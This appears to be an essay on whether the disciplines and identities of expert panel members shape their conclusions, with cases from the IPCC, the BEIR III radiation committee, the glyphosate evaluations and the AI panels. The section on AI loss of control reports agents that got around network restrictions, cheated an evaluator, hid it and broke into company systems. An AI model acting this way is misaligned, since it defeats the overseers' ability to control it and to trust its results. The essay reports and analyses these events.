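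Each report also has a short Summary for Policymakers, which governments must approve line by line. Before approving Working Group III's summary in 2022, they sent 4,954 comments on a draft of about 40 pages.

### Counts of authors and references

Researchers can measure a field's presence in an assessment by counting either the authors or the cited works that come from it. Bjurström and Polk (2011), in *Physical and economic bias in climate change research*, analysed the references in the Third Assessment of 2001 and found that the physical sciences and economics dominated. According to Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), in *Past peak prominence*, the evidence in that assessment lacked political, ethical and cultural analysis.

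Callaghan, Minx and Forster (2020), in *A topography of climate change research*, seem to contradict this, but both studies can be right. They compared the references in recent assessments with the whole literature on climate change and found social science over-represented and agriculture and engineering under-represented. If social scientists wrote 5% of all climate papers and supplied 10% of the references, they would be over-represented compared with the literature but still a small minority in the report. Getting more social science into the reports may therefore require funding more of it, as Callaghan and colleagues suggest.

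The same problem affects counts of authors. Noy (2023) finds in *Economists are not engaged enough with the IPCC* that the representation of economics is declining, most noticeably in Working Group II, where it was never strong. The Bureau may be inviting fewer economists, or fewer may be available. Few economists work on climate change. In *Why Do Relatively Few Economists Work on Climate Change?* (2021), more than 90% of the economists surveyed were concerned about climate change, but about 80% said they lacked the time and resources to work on it.

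Working Group III is the most closely studied. In *Who writes international climate change reports?*, Corbera describes a 2016 study in which he and three colleagues used CVs to trace where the group's Fifth Assessment authors had trained and who had written papers together. Most of the authors had trained in the United States or Britain, including many who represented other countries, and the dominant disciplines were engineering and economics. Of the 20 authors who wrote most often with other authors, 85% had already worked on an assessment and half had worked on at least three.

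Hughes and Paterson (2017), two members of that team, picked out 44 of the same report's 279 authors in *Narrowing the climate field*. Some had more than 15 papers cited in the report, and others were among the 20 with the highest "betweenness", a measure of how often the links between other people run through them. Of the 44, 39 were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists, the largest discipline. But the paper doesn't give the share of economists among all 279 authors, so we can't tell whether economists were more common at the centre of the network than elsewhere.

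Two-thirds of the 44 had worked on an earlier IPCC report, compared with about a quarter of all the Fifth Assessment's authors. More than three-quarters had worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre in Austria, or had written papers with people who had. At the other extreme, a quarter of the 279 had no papers cited in the report. The share was 49% among authors from the global South and 12% among those from the North.

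Authors also help to create the literature they assess. At the authors' first meeting, the organisers asked them to look for gaps in published research and consider how to fill them before the deadline. One lead author objected that the IPCC should not skew research like this. Every author of the chapter on farming and forests, except its review editors, then signed a single paper, which the report cited. In the survey by Hughes and Paterson, 67% of the central group said they had published work to fill gaps, compared with 46% of the other respondents. Only 62 people replied, and the 67% may be based on as few as 12 of them.

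*IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) counts more than 660 authors from 90 countries. A record 42% work at institutions in the global South, and 46% are women. Tandon did not count disciplines. The institution with the most authors, 13, is CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres. This may mean that agriculture will be better represented than Callaghan and colleagues found it to be, though some of those 13 could be economists.

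None of these counts can show that different authors would have reached different conclusions, because they do not record who persuaded whom. They also do not measure accuracy, since how closely a team mirrors the literature does not determine whether its conclusions are right. A few heavily cited authors may control a chapter, or they may simply have done most of the relevant research. Corbera says that the 2016 study was not meant to challenge the validity of the report's messages.

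One respondent to Hughes and Paterson's survey said it was "very hard to get your word heard" for anyone who was not from a rich country, male or an economist. This is more direct evidence than a count because it concerns the discussion itself, but it is one person's account and doesn't identify any sentence that changed as a result.

### What the reports said about West Antarctica

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by several metres. O’Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed IPCC authors and analysed documents to find out why the Fourth Assessment, published in 2007, gave no estimate of how much might be lost:

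| Report | Ice loss from West Antarctica |
|---|---|
| Third Assessment, Working Group I (2001) | Stable until 2100, with a very uncertain upper limit for the longer term |
| Fourth Assessment, Working Group I (2007) | No estimate for either period |
| Fourth Assessment, Working Group II (2007) | A range of long-term outcomes for Greenland and Antarctica combined, with a level of confidence |

Working Group I published a table projecting sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. In a note, it explained that these figures excluded any future speeding-up of the flow of ice into the sea. O'Reilly and colleagues think that many readers remembered the numbers and missed the note. According to Live Science's *Climate Report Called Too Rosy Before it's Released*, Stefan Rahmstorf, an IPCC lead author who had estimated a rise of up to 140 centimetres, said shortly before publication that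 the IPCC's figure was "obviously not the full story".

New evidence was the main cause of the change. Satellite and field observations had shown parts of the ice sheet losing ice quickly, which undermined the earlier view that it was stable. The editorial *Antarctica and the IPCC* explains that no existing model could reproduce how glaciers sped up after the floating ice in front of them broke up. The authors whom O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed also attributed the change mainly to the new data. Any panel with members who knew about these observations would have had trouble keeping the 2001 conclusion.

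According to O'Reilly and colleagues, the organisation of the Fourth Assessment Report made agreement harder. In a passage quoted in Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), they describe new data, new writing teams and a new chapter structure colliding. The Third Assessment had a single chapter on sea level. The Fourth (IPCC, 2007) put observations of the ice sheets in one chapter, projections in another, and part of the discussion of future changes in Working Group II's report. The scientists who knew what the glaciers were doing were therefore on a different team from those who had to produce the projections.

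Experts also differed by discipline. Gusheva and colleagues cite research which found that Working Group I valued models of physical processes above estimates from the climates of the distant past, and left those estimates out of its 2007 sea-level projections. Geologists had evidence that parts of the Antarctic ice sheet were much smaller when the world was only a few degrees warmer. That evidence does not show how fast the ice would be lost, which must be estimated to project sea level for the 2090s. A geologist might still have argued for a higher upper limit, while a modeller could reasonably refuse to publish a number that no model supported.

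Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012), who include all three researchers behind the West Antarctic study, offer another explanation. They propose that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and scepticism. If scientists in every field share this habit, changing the mix of fields would not remove it.

Restraint can't explain everything, though, because the Fourth Assessment gave ranges elsewhere without a consensus. Working Group I gave the full spread of estimates for climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Working Group II gave a range for the ice sheets, using much the same evidence as Working Group I. Their treatment of the ice sheets is the closest the case comes to two panels with different members judging the same hazard. But the groups also had different tasks, since Working Group II wanted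 to identify dangers for which even a vague range over centuries was useful, while Working Group I was filling in a table for one century.

The case is therefore good evidence that a panel's organisation affects how it reports uncertainty, but weaker evidence about the effect of disciplines. O'Reilly and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the IPCC authors' fields from that of the chapter structure, and both changed at the same time as the science.

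Working Group I's report for the Seventh Assessment will have a chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points. *The Cryosphere in the IPCC AR7 Working Group I* notes that the chapter's authors include both ice scientists and researchers known for their work on tipping points. If the chapter gives a wider range for West Antarctica than earlier reports, we won't know whether the new team or new research is the reason.

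### Modellers and the routes to lower emissions

Working Group III relies heavily on integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use, land and the climate in one calculation. Nordhaus's DICE, with its disputed damage estimates, is a simple example. Most of the larger models behind the IPCC's mitigation pathways instead start from a limit on warming and calculate the cheapest way to stay within it, so their builders' views enter mainly through assumptions about the costs and availability of technologies.

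Gusheva and colleagues tested the suspicion that these modellers have too much influence. They examined all 33,585 references in the six Working Group III reports and counted the works by researchers who had used such models. These works made up an average of 10.2% of the references in each report, compared with 1% to 5% of published research on mitigation. In each report, their share was three to eight times their share of that research.

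They then looked at the Summaries for Policymakers, in which each statement lists the chapters that support it. In the last four assessments, chapters with more than 20% of their references from modellers made up 14.4% of the chapters but received 28.8% of the summaries' citations. This measure is indirect, because a statement that cites one of these chapters may depend on the chapter's other references, which are usually the majority.

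A small group did most of this work. On average, 12 researchers wrote or co-wrote more than half of the modelling research in a report, and since the Second Assessment most of the leading modellers have also been IPCC authors. It would be natural to conclude that modellers were citing themselves into prominence, but the two latest reports do not fit that explanation well:

| | Fifth Assessment | Sixth Assessment |
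|---|---|---|
| Leading modellers who were also IPCC authors | 76% | 83% |
| Chapters with more than 10% of references from modellers | Over 60% | 20% |

The leading modellers were slightly more likely to be IPCC authors for the Sixth Assessment, but their research made up a smaller share of it. Gusheva and colleagues think the most likely reason is that modelling had become a smaller part of the mitigation literature. The choice of other authors may also have contributed, since an expert meeting had recommended inviting critics of the models to be authors.

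Gusheva and colleagues suggest that the models may have affected the conclusions in two ways. They may have drawn attention away from options such as changes in behaviour and towards bioenergy with carbon capture, which means burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. They may also have made a carbon price look essential, because it is the only policy that the models represent explicitly. Both are plausible, but the study counted references and did not compare the pathways with those that another field would have recommended.

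That comparison is hard to make with the IPCC's own material. Critics of the Sixth Assessment's scenario database say that its templates, which came from the modellers' own consortium, made it difficult to submit results from other kinds of model. If so, the database is little help in judging how different the pathways would have been with other modellers involved.

The models are also prominent for reasons unrelated to who writes the reports. No other field had combined its results so systematically for policymakers. The models' findings are global, so governments may find them easier to approve than statements that point to particular countries.

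### Authors and their home governments

Crippa and Bayer tested more directly whether an author's identity changes the text, using the country where the author works. They studied governments' comments on the draft summary of Working Group III's 2022 report. Each paragraph of the summary lists the chapters it draws on, so they could identify who was responsible for it and count how many of those people worked in the country that had sent the comment.

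The United States, for instance, asked why a figure showed solar panels supplying only 3% of electricity and onshore wind 6% when their capacity was about the same. The figure came from two chapters with 24 authors, four of whom worked in the United States. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity as solar panels of the same capacity.

Crippa and Bayer analysed 3,646 comments, of which 31% led to a change in the text and 8% to a deletion. They compared each government's success in different parts of the summary, after allowing for how readily authors changed each part. They used this method because rich countries supply more authors and may also write better comments, which makes a simple comparison between countries unreliable.

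By this calculation, a government with no authors on the relevant team had about a 43% chance of success, compared with 63% for one that supplied about a third of the academic authors. Crippa and Bayer attribute the difference to career incentives, since authors can gain from good relations with a government that funds research and makes appointments, even if nobody pressures them.

They also surveyed 225 authors of the last two assessments and gave them invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment. One comment, for example, asked the authors to lower "high confidence" to "medium-to-high confidence" in a statement about crop failures. Half of the comments carried the name of the author's own government, and the order was random. The results did not match those for the real comments:

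| Authors | Real comments: effect of each extra 1% of authors from the same country | Experiment: effect of naming the author's own government |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | +0.7 points | −3 points |
| Academics and staff of research institutes | +0.5 points | −4 points |
| Everyone else | +0.5 points | −18 points |

The figures are changes in the chance that authors accepted a comment. The bottom figure in the first column was not statistically significant, but it is so close to the academics' figure that the study does not show that academics behaved differently. In the second column, only the bottom figure came close to significance, and it comes from 19 people.

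Crippa and Bayer suggest that the experiment found no favouritism because authors decided alone, where bias would be visible, and had no underlying report they could use to justify a choice. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The experiment also had only 167 authors, and they estimate that it needed about 400.

The results for real comments may have another explanation. Britain may write its best comments on subjects that British researchers know well, and those researchers may have written the sections on those subjects. Adjusting for each country's average success and each section's average difficulty does not remove this advantage. Some officials may even have consulted a section's authors before commenting on it. Crippa and Bayer found that governments were no more likely to comment on sections that their own researchers had written. This makes deliberate targeting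 less likely, but leaves open whether governments wrote better comments on those sections.

An accepted comment may also be unbiased. Crippa and Bayer counted any change that addressed a comment's point, so the clearer caption about wind power counts the same as a weakened finding. The study shows fairly convincingly that authors' countries are associated with which edits succeed, but not how often those edits made the summary less accurate.

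### What a test of discipline would need

The same method could test for effects of discipline if researchers applied it to expert reviewers' comments, since governments do not belong to a discipline. The IPCC publishes these comments under the reviewers' names, so researchers could use CVs to classify reviewers and authors by field. They could then ask whether an economist's comment is more likely to succeed when economists make up more of the chapter team, controlling for the chapter and for how often economists' comments succeed in general.

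A positive result would be even harder to interpret than the one for nationality. Chapters on carbon prices have many economists as authors, and economists are also likely to write the best comments on carbon prices, so authors from any field should accept more of those comments. To separate merit from loyalty to a discipline, researchers would need judges to rate each comment without knowing who wrote it. They could also run an experiment in which authors see the same comment under the name of an economist or an ecologist, with enough authors to detect a modest effect.

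Even that would show only which edits succeed. To find out whether the mix of fields changes a conclusion, the IPCC could ask two teams to assess the same question from the same literature, one mostly of modellers and the other of people from several fields. It has enough candidates, with about four nominees for every place. Both teams would rate their confidence in the same statements and give ranges for the same quantities. The IPCC would also need several teams with the same mix of fields, to see how much their answers differ when only the individuals change.

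## Official panels on radiation, glyphosate and AI

Nobody has run that experiment at the IPCC. The closest substitutes are cases where official panels judged the same hazard and disagreed. In one case, the same committee, with almost the same members, produced two different reports fourteen months apart.

### A radiation committee that reported twice

In 1976 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the effects of low doses of radiation. The Academy gave the work to its Committee on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiations, whose report, the third in a series, became known as BEIR III. The radiologist Jacob Fabrikant, one of the committee's 22 members, lists their fields in *The Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (1980) as biology, biophysics, biostatistics, epidemiology, genetics, mathematics, medicine, physics, public health and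 the radiological sciences.

The hardest question was how many cancers a low dose causes, and studies of people could not answer it directly. Fabrikant estimated that if researchers need 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed people to detect the extra cancers from 100 rads (the unit of absorbed dose then in use), they need about 100,000 in each group for 10 rads and 10 million for 1 rad. Ten rads is roughly the dose from a century of natural background radiation. The committee therefore had to start from the cancers that followed higher doses, mainly among atomic bomb survivors, and extend a curve down to low doses.

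The committee considered three curves for X-rays and gamma rays. If *D* is the dose and *a* and *b* are constants, the extra risk is *aD* on the linear curve, *bD*² on the quadratic curve and *aD* + *bD*² on the linear-quadratic curve. If 100 rads causes 100 extra cancers in some population, 10 rads causes 10 on the linear curve and 1 on the quadratic curve. The linear-quadratic answer depends on the dose at which the two terms are equal, which was 116 rads in one of the committee's fits. The extra cancers are then proportional to *D*(1 + *D*/116), which is 186 for 100 rads and 10.9 for 10 rads, so 10 rads causes about 6.

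The committee's own estimates, in extra cancer deaths per million people after a single dose of 10 rads, varied in the same order:

| Curve | Worked example | Committee's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 1,671 to 5,014 |
| Linear-quadratic | 6 | 766 to 2,255 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 95 to 276 |

Without the dose, about 163,800 of the million people would die of cancer. The linear estimates are about 18 times the quadratic ones because the committee's linear and quadratic curves for solid cancers meet at about 190 rads. Each range also covers two assumptions about how the extra risk develops as people age, and the choice between them changes the estimate threefold, more than switching from the linear to the linear-quadratic curve does.

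The chair, Edward Radford, was an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh who defended the linear curve. He relied on about 50 studies of irradiated people. The newest suggested that the risk per rad was about the same at 10 to 50 rads as at higher doses. He distrusted animal experiments because laboratory animals are inbred and short-lived, and he cited cell studies in which splitting a dose into two made cells more likely to turn cancerous.

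Harald Rossi, a physicist at Columbia University, favoured the quadratic curve. He had helped to develop a theory that radiation harms a cell when pairs of small lesions combine, which becomes much less likely as the dose falls. Rossi accepted that the theory alone could not establish the shape of the curve for cancer, but thought that most animal experiments and the deaths at Nagasaki also supported a quadratic curve. He found no excess of cancer at Nagasaki below about 300 rads, and attributed the excess at those doses in Hiroshima to neutrons, which the Nagasaki bomb had hardly produced. Radford replied that the Nagasaki group was small and that death certificates missed many cancers. Data from the city's tumour registry, which recorded cases instead of deaths, fitted a straight line.

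Epidemiologists and physicists were each divided among themselves, although this looks like a dispute between fields, with an epidemiologist trusting studies of people and a physicist giving more weight to laboratory work. Radford's case against Rossi's theory drew on Goodhead, who was, like Rossi, a specialist in the physics of radiation damage and had found that the theory predicted cell mutations badly. Two cancer epidemiologists, Gilbert Beebe and Charles Land, helped to rewrite the estimates that Radford had defended.

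In October 1977 the subcommittee on cancer voted to use the linear curve for every cancer except leukaemia. Radford later explained that members had been short of time and had not debated the curve in detail, partly because the Academy's 1972 report had already adopted it. The Academy released the new report in May 1979, then stopped distributing it after learning that many members thought the cancer section did not reflect the range of opinion. Its president, Philip Handler, appointed seven members, not including Radford or Rossi, to rewrite the section.

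The result was the National Academy of Sciences' *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), which preferred the linear-quadratic curve for most cancers and used the other two as upper and lower limits. Radford and Rossi both published dissents in it. Radford complained that the full subcommittee had not met since December 1978 and that few members had replied to mailed requests for comments.

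The change of curve more than halved the estimated number of deaths. Radford also wanted to count nonfatal cancers, and on that basis he estimated that 10 rads would cause about 5,000 cases per million men and 10,000 per million women. Another member, Edward Webster, accepted the linear-quadratic curve but thought the preferred estimates were about three times too high. He objected to the drafters using leukaemia data to adjust the figures for other cancers. Radford disliked the same step for the opposite reason, writing that "the leukemia tail is still wagging the radiogenic cancer dog".

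Only one member died between the two versions, so a change in membership can hardly explain the change in the conclusion. The Academy's choice of drafters is a better explanation. Even when a panel has the right mix of fields, its conclusion can depend on which members write the text.

A committee with different members produced surprisingly similar estimates. Fabrikant compared BEIR III's preferred range of 77 to 226 deaths per million people per rad with the range of 75 to 175 that a United Nations scientific committee had estimated in 1977 using a linear curve. The two committees' estimates were much closer to each other than those from BEIR III's highest and lowest curves. The UN committee had evidently made other choices that offset the effect of its curve, so the choice of curve does not by itself determine a panel's estimate.

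Handler told the Environmental Protection Agency that it could use the linear estimates if "social values dictate a conservative approach" and the linear-quadratic ones if it wanted the scientists' best judgment. Rossi feared that regulators would just use the highest estimate available. The radiation scientists surveyed decades later made the same distinction between what they believed and what they wanted standards to assume.

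### Glyphosate in 2015

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which belongs to the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Less than eight months later, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) judged it unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Nature's *Debate rages over herbicide's cancer risk* (2015) called these "apparently different conclusions", and much of the difference does come from what each body examined:

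| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 scientists assembled for one evaluation of five pesticides | Experts from EU member states, reviewing a German agency's draft |
| Studies | Publicly available ones | More studies, including some that IARC did not consider |
| Substance | Glyphosate and the products that contain it | Glyphosate alone |
| Rats | Significant effects in two studies | No significant increase in any of nine studies |
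| Mice | Positive trends in two studies | Same trends judged not significant |

The figures on animals come from an EFSA fact sheet (2015). The account of IARC's method comes from *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*, which describes temporary groups that work for about a year and finish with an eight-day meeting.

IARC and EFSA both had to judge studies of people and animals, so both needed epidemiologists and toxicologists, and their mix of disciplines was probably similar. They differed more clearly as institutions, because IARC brought together individual scientists for a single task, while EFSA relied on experts from countries that regulate pesticides.

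According to Food Safety News' *EFSA Finds Glyphosate Unlikely to Cause Cancer in Humans* (2015), EFSA concluded that the distinction between glyphosate and products containing it "mainly explains" why the two bodies weighed the data differently. EFSA thought that other ingredients probably caused the genetic damage seen with some of these products. If EFSA is right, two panels with identical expertise could have reached different conclusions.

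Specialists quoted in Stabroek News' *Mixed message on weed-killer reflects reality of scientific uncertainty* (2015) gave the difference between hazard and risk as another reason the two conclusions differed. A hazard can cause cancer in some circumstances, while the risk also depends on how much people are exposed. That distinction helps consumers but does not reconcile the two conclusions, because EFSA also said glyphosate was unlikely to be a *hazard*.

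IARC and EFSA disagreed mainly about whether glyphosate causes cancer in animals, and their findings on humans were closer. IARC's report, as quoted in *EPA and Other Regulators' Assessments of IARC* by the manufacturer, Bayer, found "sufficient evidence" in animals but only "limited evidence" in humans, based on an association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. ARC2020 reports that, according to EFSA, all but one of the member states' experts saw no proof of causation in either humans or animals.

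The rat and mouse studies that both bodies examined are the best place to look for an effect of membership, because the evidence was the same. Even here, the choice of statistical test may matter more than who applied it. Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice no dose, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and 0, 0, 1 and 3 of them develop a rare tumour. If the researchers compare only the high-dose and untreated groups, all three tumours would fall in the high-dose group by chance about 12% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. If they test for a trend across all four groups, an upward trend at least this strong would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. Both calculations are correct, so whether a panel reports a cancer effect can depend on which test its guidelines recommend and how much its members trust a trend based on four tumours.

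Other regulators reached conclusions similar to EFSA's, including Canada's pesticide agency in April 2015. A joint evaluation by the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization did not confirm IARC's finding either. According to an EFSA timeline, a committee of the European Chemicals Agency later concluded that classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen was not justified. These bodies had different members, so it is unlikely that EFSA's answer depended on a few individuals. But they may still share a way of working, because regulators usually have access to companies' unpublished studies and tend to employ people trained to apply the same test guidelines.

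This leaves little for differences in discipline to explain, although type of employer could matter, as it does among toxicologists. It does not show that EFSA was right. Scientists who defended IARC argued that the German draft had serious flaws and misjudged the cancer hazard.

### Who sits on the AI panels

Two international expert groups now assess AI. The first writes a series of reports on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that more than 100 experts contributed and that the writers had full discretion over the content. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, chaired the work. The second group is the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

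The Safety Report credits its writers by institution and not by discipline. The full text, by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), names nine people in its leading roles:

| Type of institution | Lead writers, chapter leads and core writers |
|---|---|
| AI and computing research institutes | Carina Prunkl (Inria), Maksym Andriushchenko (ELLIS Institute Tübingen), Shalaleh Rismani (Mila) |
| Universities | Ben Bucknall (Oxford), Conor McGlynn (Harvard), Nestor Maslej (Stanford) |
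| AI safety and policy organisations | Malcolm Murray (SaferAI), Philip Fox (KIRA Center) |
| Independent | Stephen Clare |

A person's institution is only a rough guide to their field. Prunkl, for instance, works at a computing institute but trained as a philosopher. The larger writing group included Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student in computation, cognition and language who co-wrote the section on current capabilities, according to the University of Cambridge's *MMLL PhD student contributes to International AI Safety Report 2026*.

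Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's page for the report lists them by country and post. Brazil's adviser is a professor at an institute of mathematics and computer science, and Canada's is the government's chief science adviser. Because governments chose these advisers, the mix of fields depends partly on whom each country regards as its AI expert.

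The UN panel ranges more widely, as ten of its members show:

| Field | Members |
|---|---|
| AI and computer science, outside companies | Yoshua Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf, Anna Korhonen, Mennatallah El-Assady, Piotr Sankowski, Qinghua Lu |
| AI research in companies | Joelle Barral (Google DeepMind), Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft) |
| Philosophy | Mark Coeckelbergh |
| Journalism | Maria Ressa |

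The ten names come from announcements by the panel, ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Appointment to UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Eight of the ten people work in computing, but this probably overstates the field's share of all 40 members, since ELLIS publicised only its own four researchers. Official descriptions focus on traits other than discipline. Minkara, writing for a UN information centre, groups the members by sector: academia, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports their nationalities and notes the balance of regions and of men and women.

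Governments' comments on the membership were also about countries and interests, not disciplines. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert nominated by Russia. Iran wanted developing countries to have a voice, while the European Union and Britain stressed independence and scientific rigour. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres partly answers these concerns by noting that members serve in a personal capacity and that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates.

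People could have the same doubts about company employees on the panel as they have about industry toxicologists. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is somewhat reassuring, because those in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction. But answering a survey privately is different from helping to write a public report about AI companies as a Google DeepMind employee.

### What the AI panels said about losing control

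In February 2026 the Safety Report judged that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were getting better at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. It defined loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addressed the subject in September, after a serious incident, in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The paper describes how, between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel found that stopping these agents did not show that people could keep control of more capable ones, but it gave no probability or date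 for a severe loss of control.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses stronger language, including that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report did, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Because people regained control in the summer's incident, it comes closer to meeting this definition than the Safety Report's. The change of definition could therefore explain part of the apparent hardening of expert opinion between February and September.

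The UN panel gave two interpretations of the incident. One was that the people involved had neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, which the panel called the graver concern, was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. A security engineer might have made the first interpretation the main finding. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, has long warned about the second, but this does not show that he determined the emphasis, since the agents' attempts at concealment were evidence for that interpretation.

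Bengio chaired one body and co-chairs the other, which also weakens any comparison between them, because they did not independently agree that safeguards are inadequate. Their remits also differ, as the Safety Report concentrates on capabilities and risks, while the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* also covers health, education, culture and human rights. According to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the *Preliminary Report* found that the complexity of tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months, so the evidence changed even in the few months between the two bodies' reports.

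The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) requires its writers to explain where and why experts disagree, and lets them note dissenting views when attempts at consensus fail. The UN brief instead separates what the incident showed from what might happen later, and reviews policy options without recommending any. That avoids some disputes, but readers cannot tell how many of the 40 members thought the graver interpretation was right. Readers of BEIR III learned far more about its panel's disagreements, because Radford and Rossi signed their dissents and gave their calculations.

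### Eight possible glyphosate panels

IARC and EFSA differed in their members, the substance they assessed and the studies they used, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of membership. Isolating it would take at least one more panel, such as IARC's 17 scientists assessing pure glyphosate with EFSA's studies. The AI panels are harder to compare because the date and the definition of loss of control also changed, and the chair was partly the same.

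BEIR III is more useful because its conclusion changed while its members, its question and most of its evidence stayed the same. But this one case cannot show how often panels change their conclusions without changing their members.

Cases are more useful for finding the step at which experts disagree. Radiation experts disagreed about whether laboratory work should help to choose the curve, and glyphosate experts disagreed, at least partly, about how to interpret a few tumours in rats and mice. Once a panel has found that step, it can calculate the answer each way, as BEIR III did when it published results for all three curves. Its readers could see that Radford's preferred curve predicted about 18 times as many deaths as Rossi's. The UN brief on AI contains no estimate to recalculate, so its readers cannot work out how much a different panel might have changed it.

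## What weight to give the only member from a field

An organiser who wants many fields on a small panel can often invite only one person from some of them. The other members may treat that person's opinion as the whole field's. When nine engineers put the risk of an accident at 1% and one ecologist puts it at 10%, the pooled figure depends mostly on how much weight the ecologist's estimate gets. But the ecologist may know things that would change the engineers' minds, and those things may never come up.

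### Facts that only one member knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight points in his favour, and B and C had four each. Of the 18 groups in which every member read everything, 83% chose A.

In another 38 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and no two members read the same two. Each group had all the facts between its members, and members were told that others might know things they did not. Only 18% of these groups chose A. Psychologists now call this kind of task a hidden profile, because the best option stays hidden until people pool what each of them alone knows.

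People who were alone in their view did especially badly. In 25 groups across all versions of the experiment, three members initially agreed and one preferred someone else. The lone member's candidate never won. All seven groups that identified A from scattered facts included at least two people who favoured him at the start.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. The more members who know a fact, the more likely one of them will mention it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all nine engineers know will come up 96% of the time, and one that only the ecologist knows will come up 30% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already think.

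Later research mostly supports this. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information. The proportion of unshared information that a group pooled had a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of its decision, according to *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). Paying people does not seem to solve the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants for choosing the best option, but their groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing.

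Groups don't always fail at these tasks, though. In Sharika and colleagues' own experiment, 23 of 44 groups picked the right candidate for a university lectureship. Psychologists also designed the tasks so that the shared facts would mislead. On a real panel, the engineers' shared facts may support the right conclusion, and nobody can know beforehand whether the ecologist has a crucial fact that the others lack.

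### Saying who knows what

Announcing each member's expertise helps a group use it. *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, 1995) describes an experiment in which groups of three tried to solve a murder, with each member holding extra clues about one suspect. When everyone knew who had the extra clues about whom, groups mentioned more of them and named the right culprit more often. Telling members only about their own speciality did not have this effect. In another experiment, which its designers described for Social Science Space, groups discussed the expert's unique information much more thoroughly if more than half of the members knew who the expert was.

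Before discussion starts, a panel's chair could therefore tell everyone which parts of the question the ecologist has studied, because a list of names and employers is probably not enough.

Sharing all the facts may not be enough either. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and others that almost half of groups would miss the best option even if members shared all they knew, because people judge new facts by whether they fit the view they already hold. They also cite an experiment in which 40% of groups that exchanged facts before preferences found the best option, compared with 7% of those that exchanged preferences first.

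That result raises a concern about the IDEA protocol, in which members see each other's first estimates before they talk. Hiding the names may help, but if nine members answer 1% and one answers 10%, everyone can still see the majority view. An organiser could collect private estimates as usual and hold them back until members have exchanged their evidence. Nobody seems to have tested this with risk estimates. People may hold these less firmly than a choice between candidates, or more firmly if they have published them.

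### One person treated as a whole field

Kanter (1977), in *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life*, studied how being heavily outnumbered by men affected women in an industrial corporation. Kanter called groups "skewed" when the split was as lopsided as about 85 to 15, and called those in the minority "tokens" because colleagues treated them as representatives of their kind rather than as individuals.

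Nine engineers and one ecologist make a skewed group by Kanter's standard, but the women she studied in a 1970s company faced many disadvantages besides being outnumbered. In *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, Zimmer criticises Kanter's theory for being gender-neutral, which suggests that we should not expect everyone who is outnumbered to be treated the same way.

*Tokens in the Tower* (Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues, 2006) tested Kanter's ideas on men and women in universities. In its first study, the proportions of men and women in a group affected only how alike people seemed. Both men and women saw women as more alike than men, especially where there were very few women. If something similar happens with disciplines, engineers on a panel with one ecologist will overestimate how far other ecologists share that colleague's view, and the ecologist may do so too.

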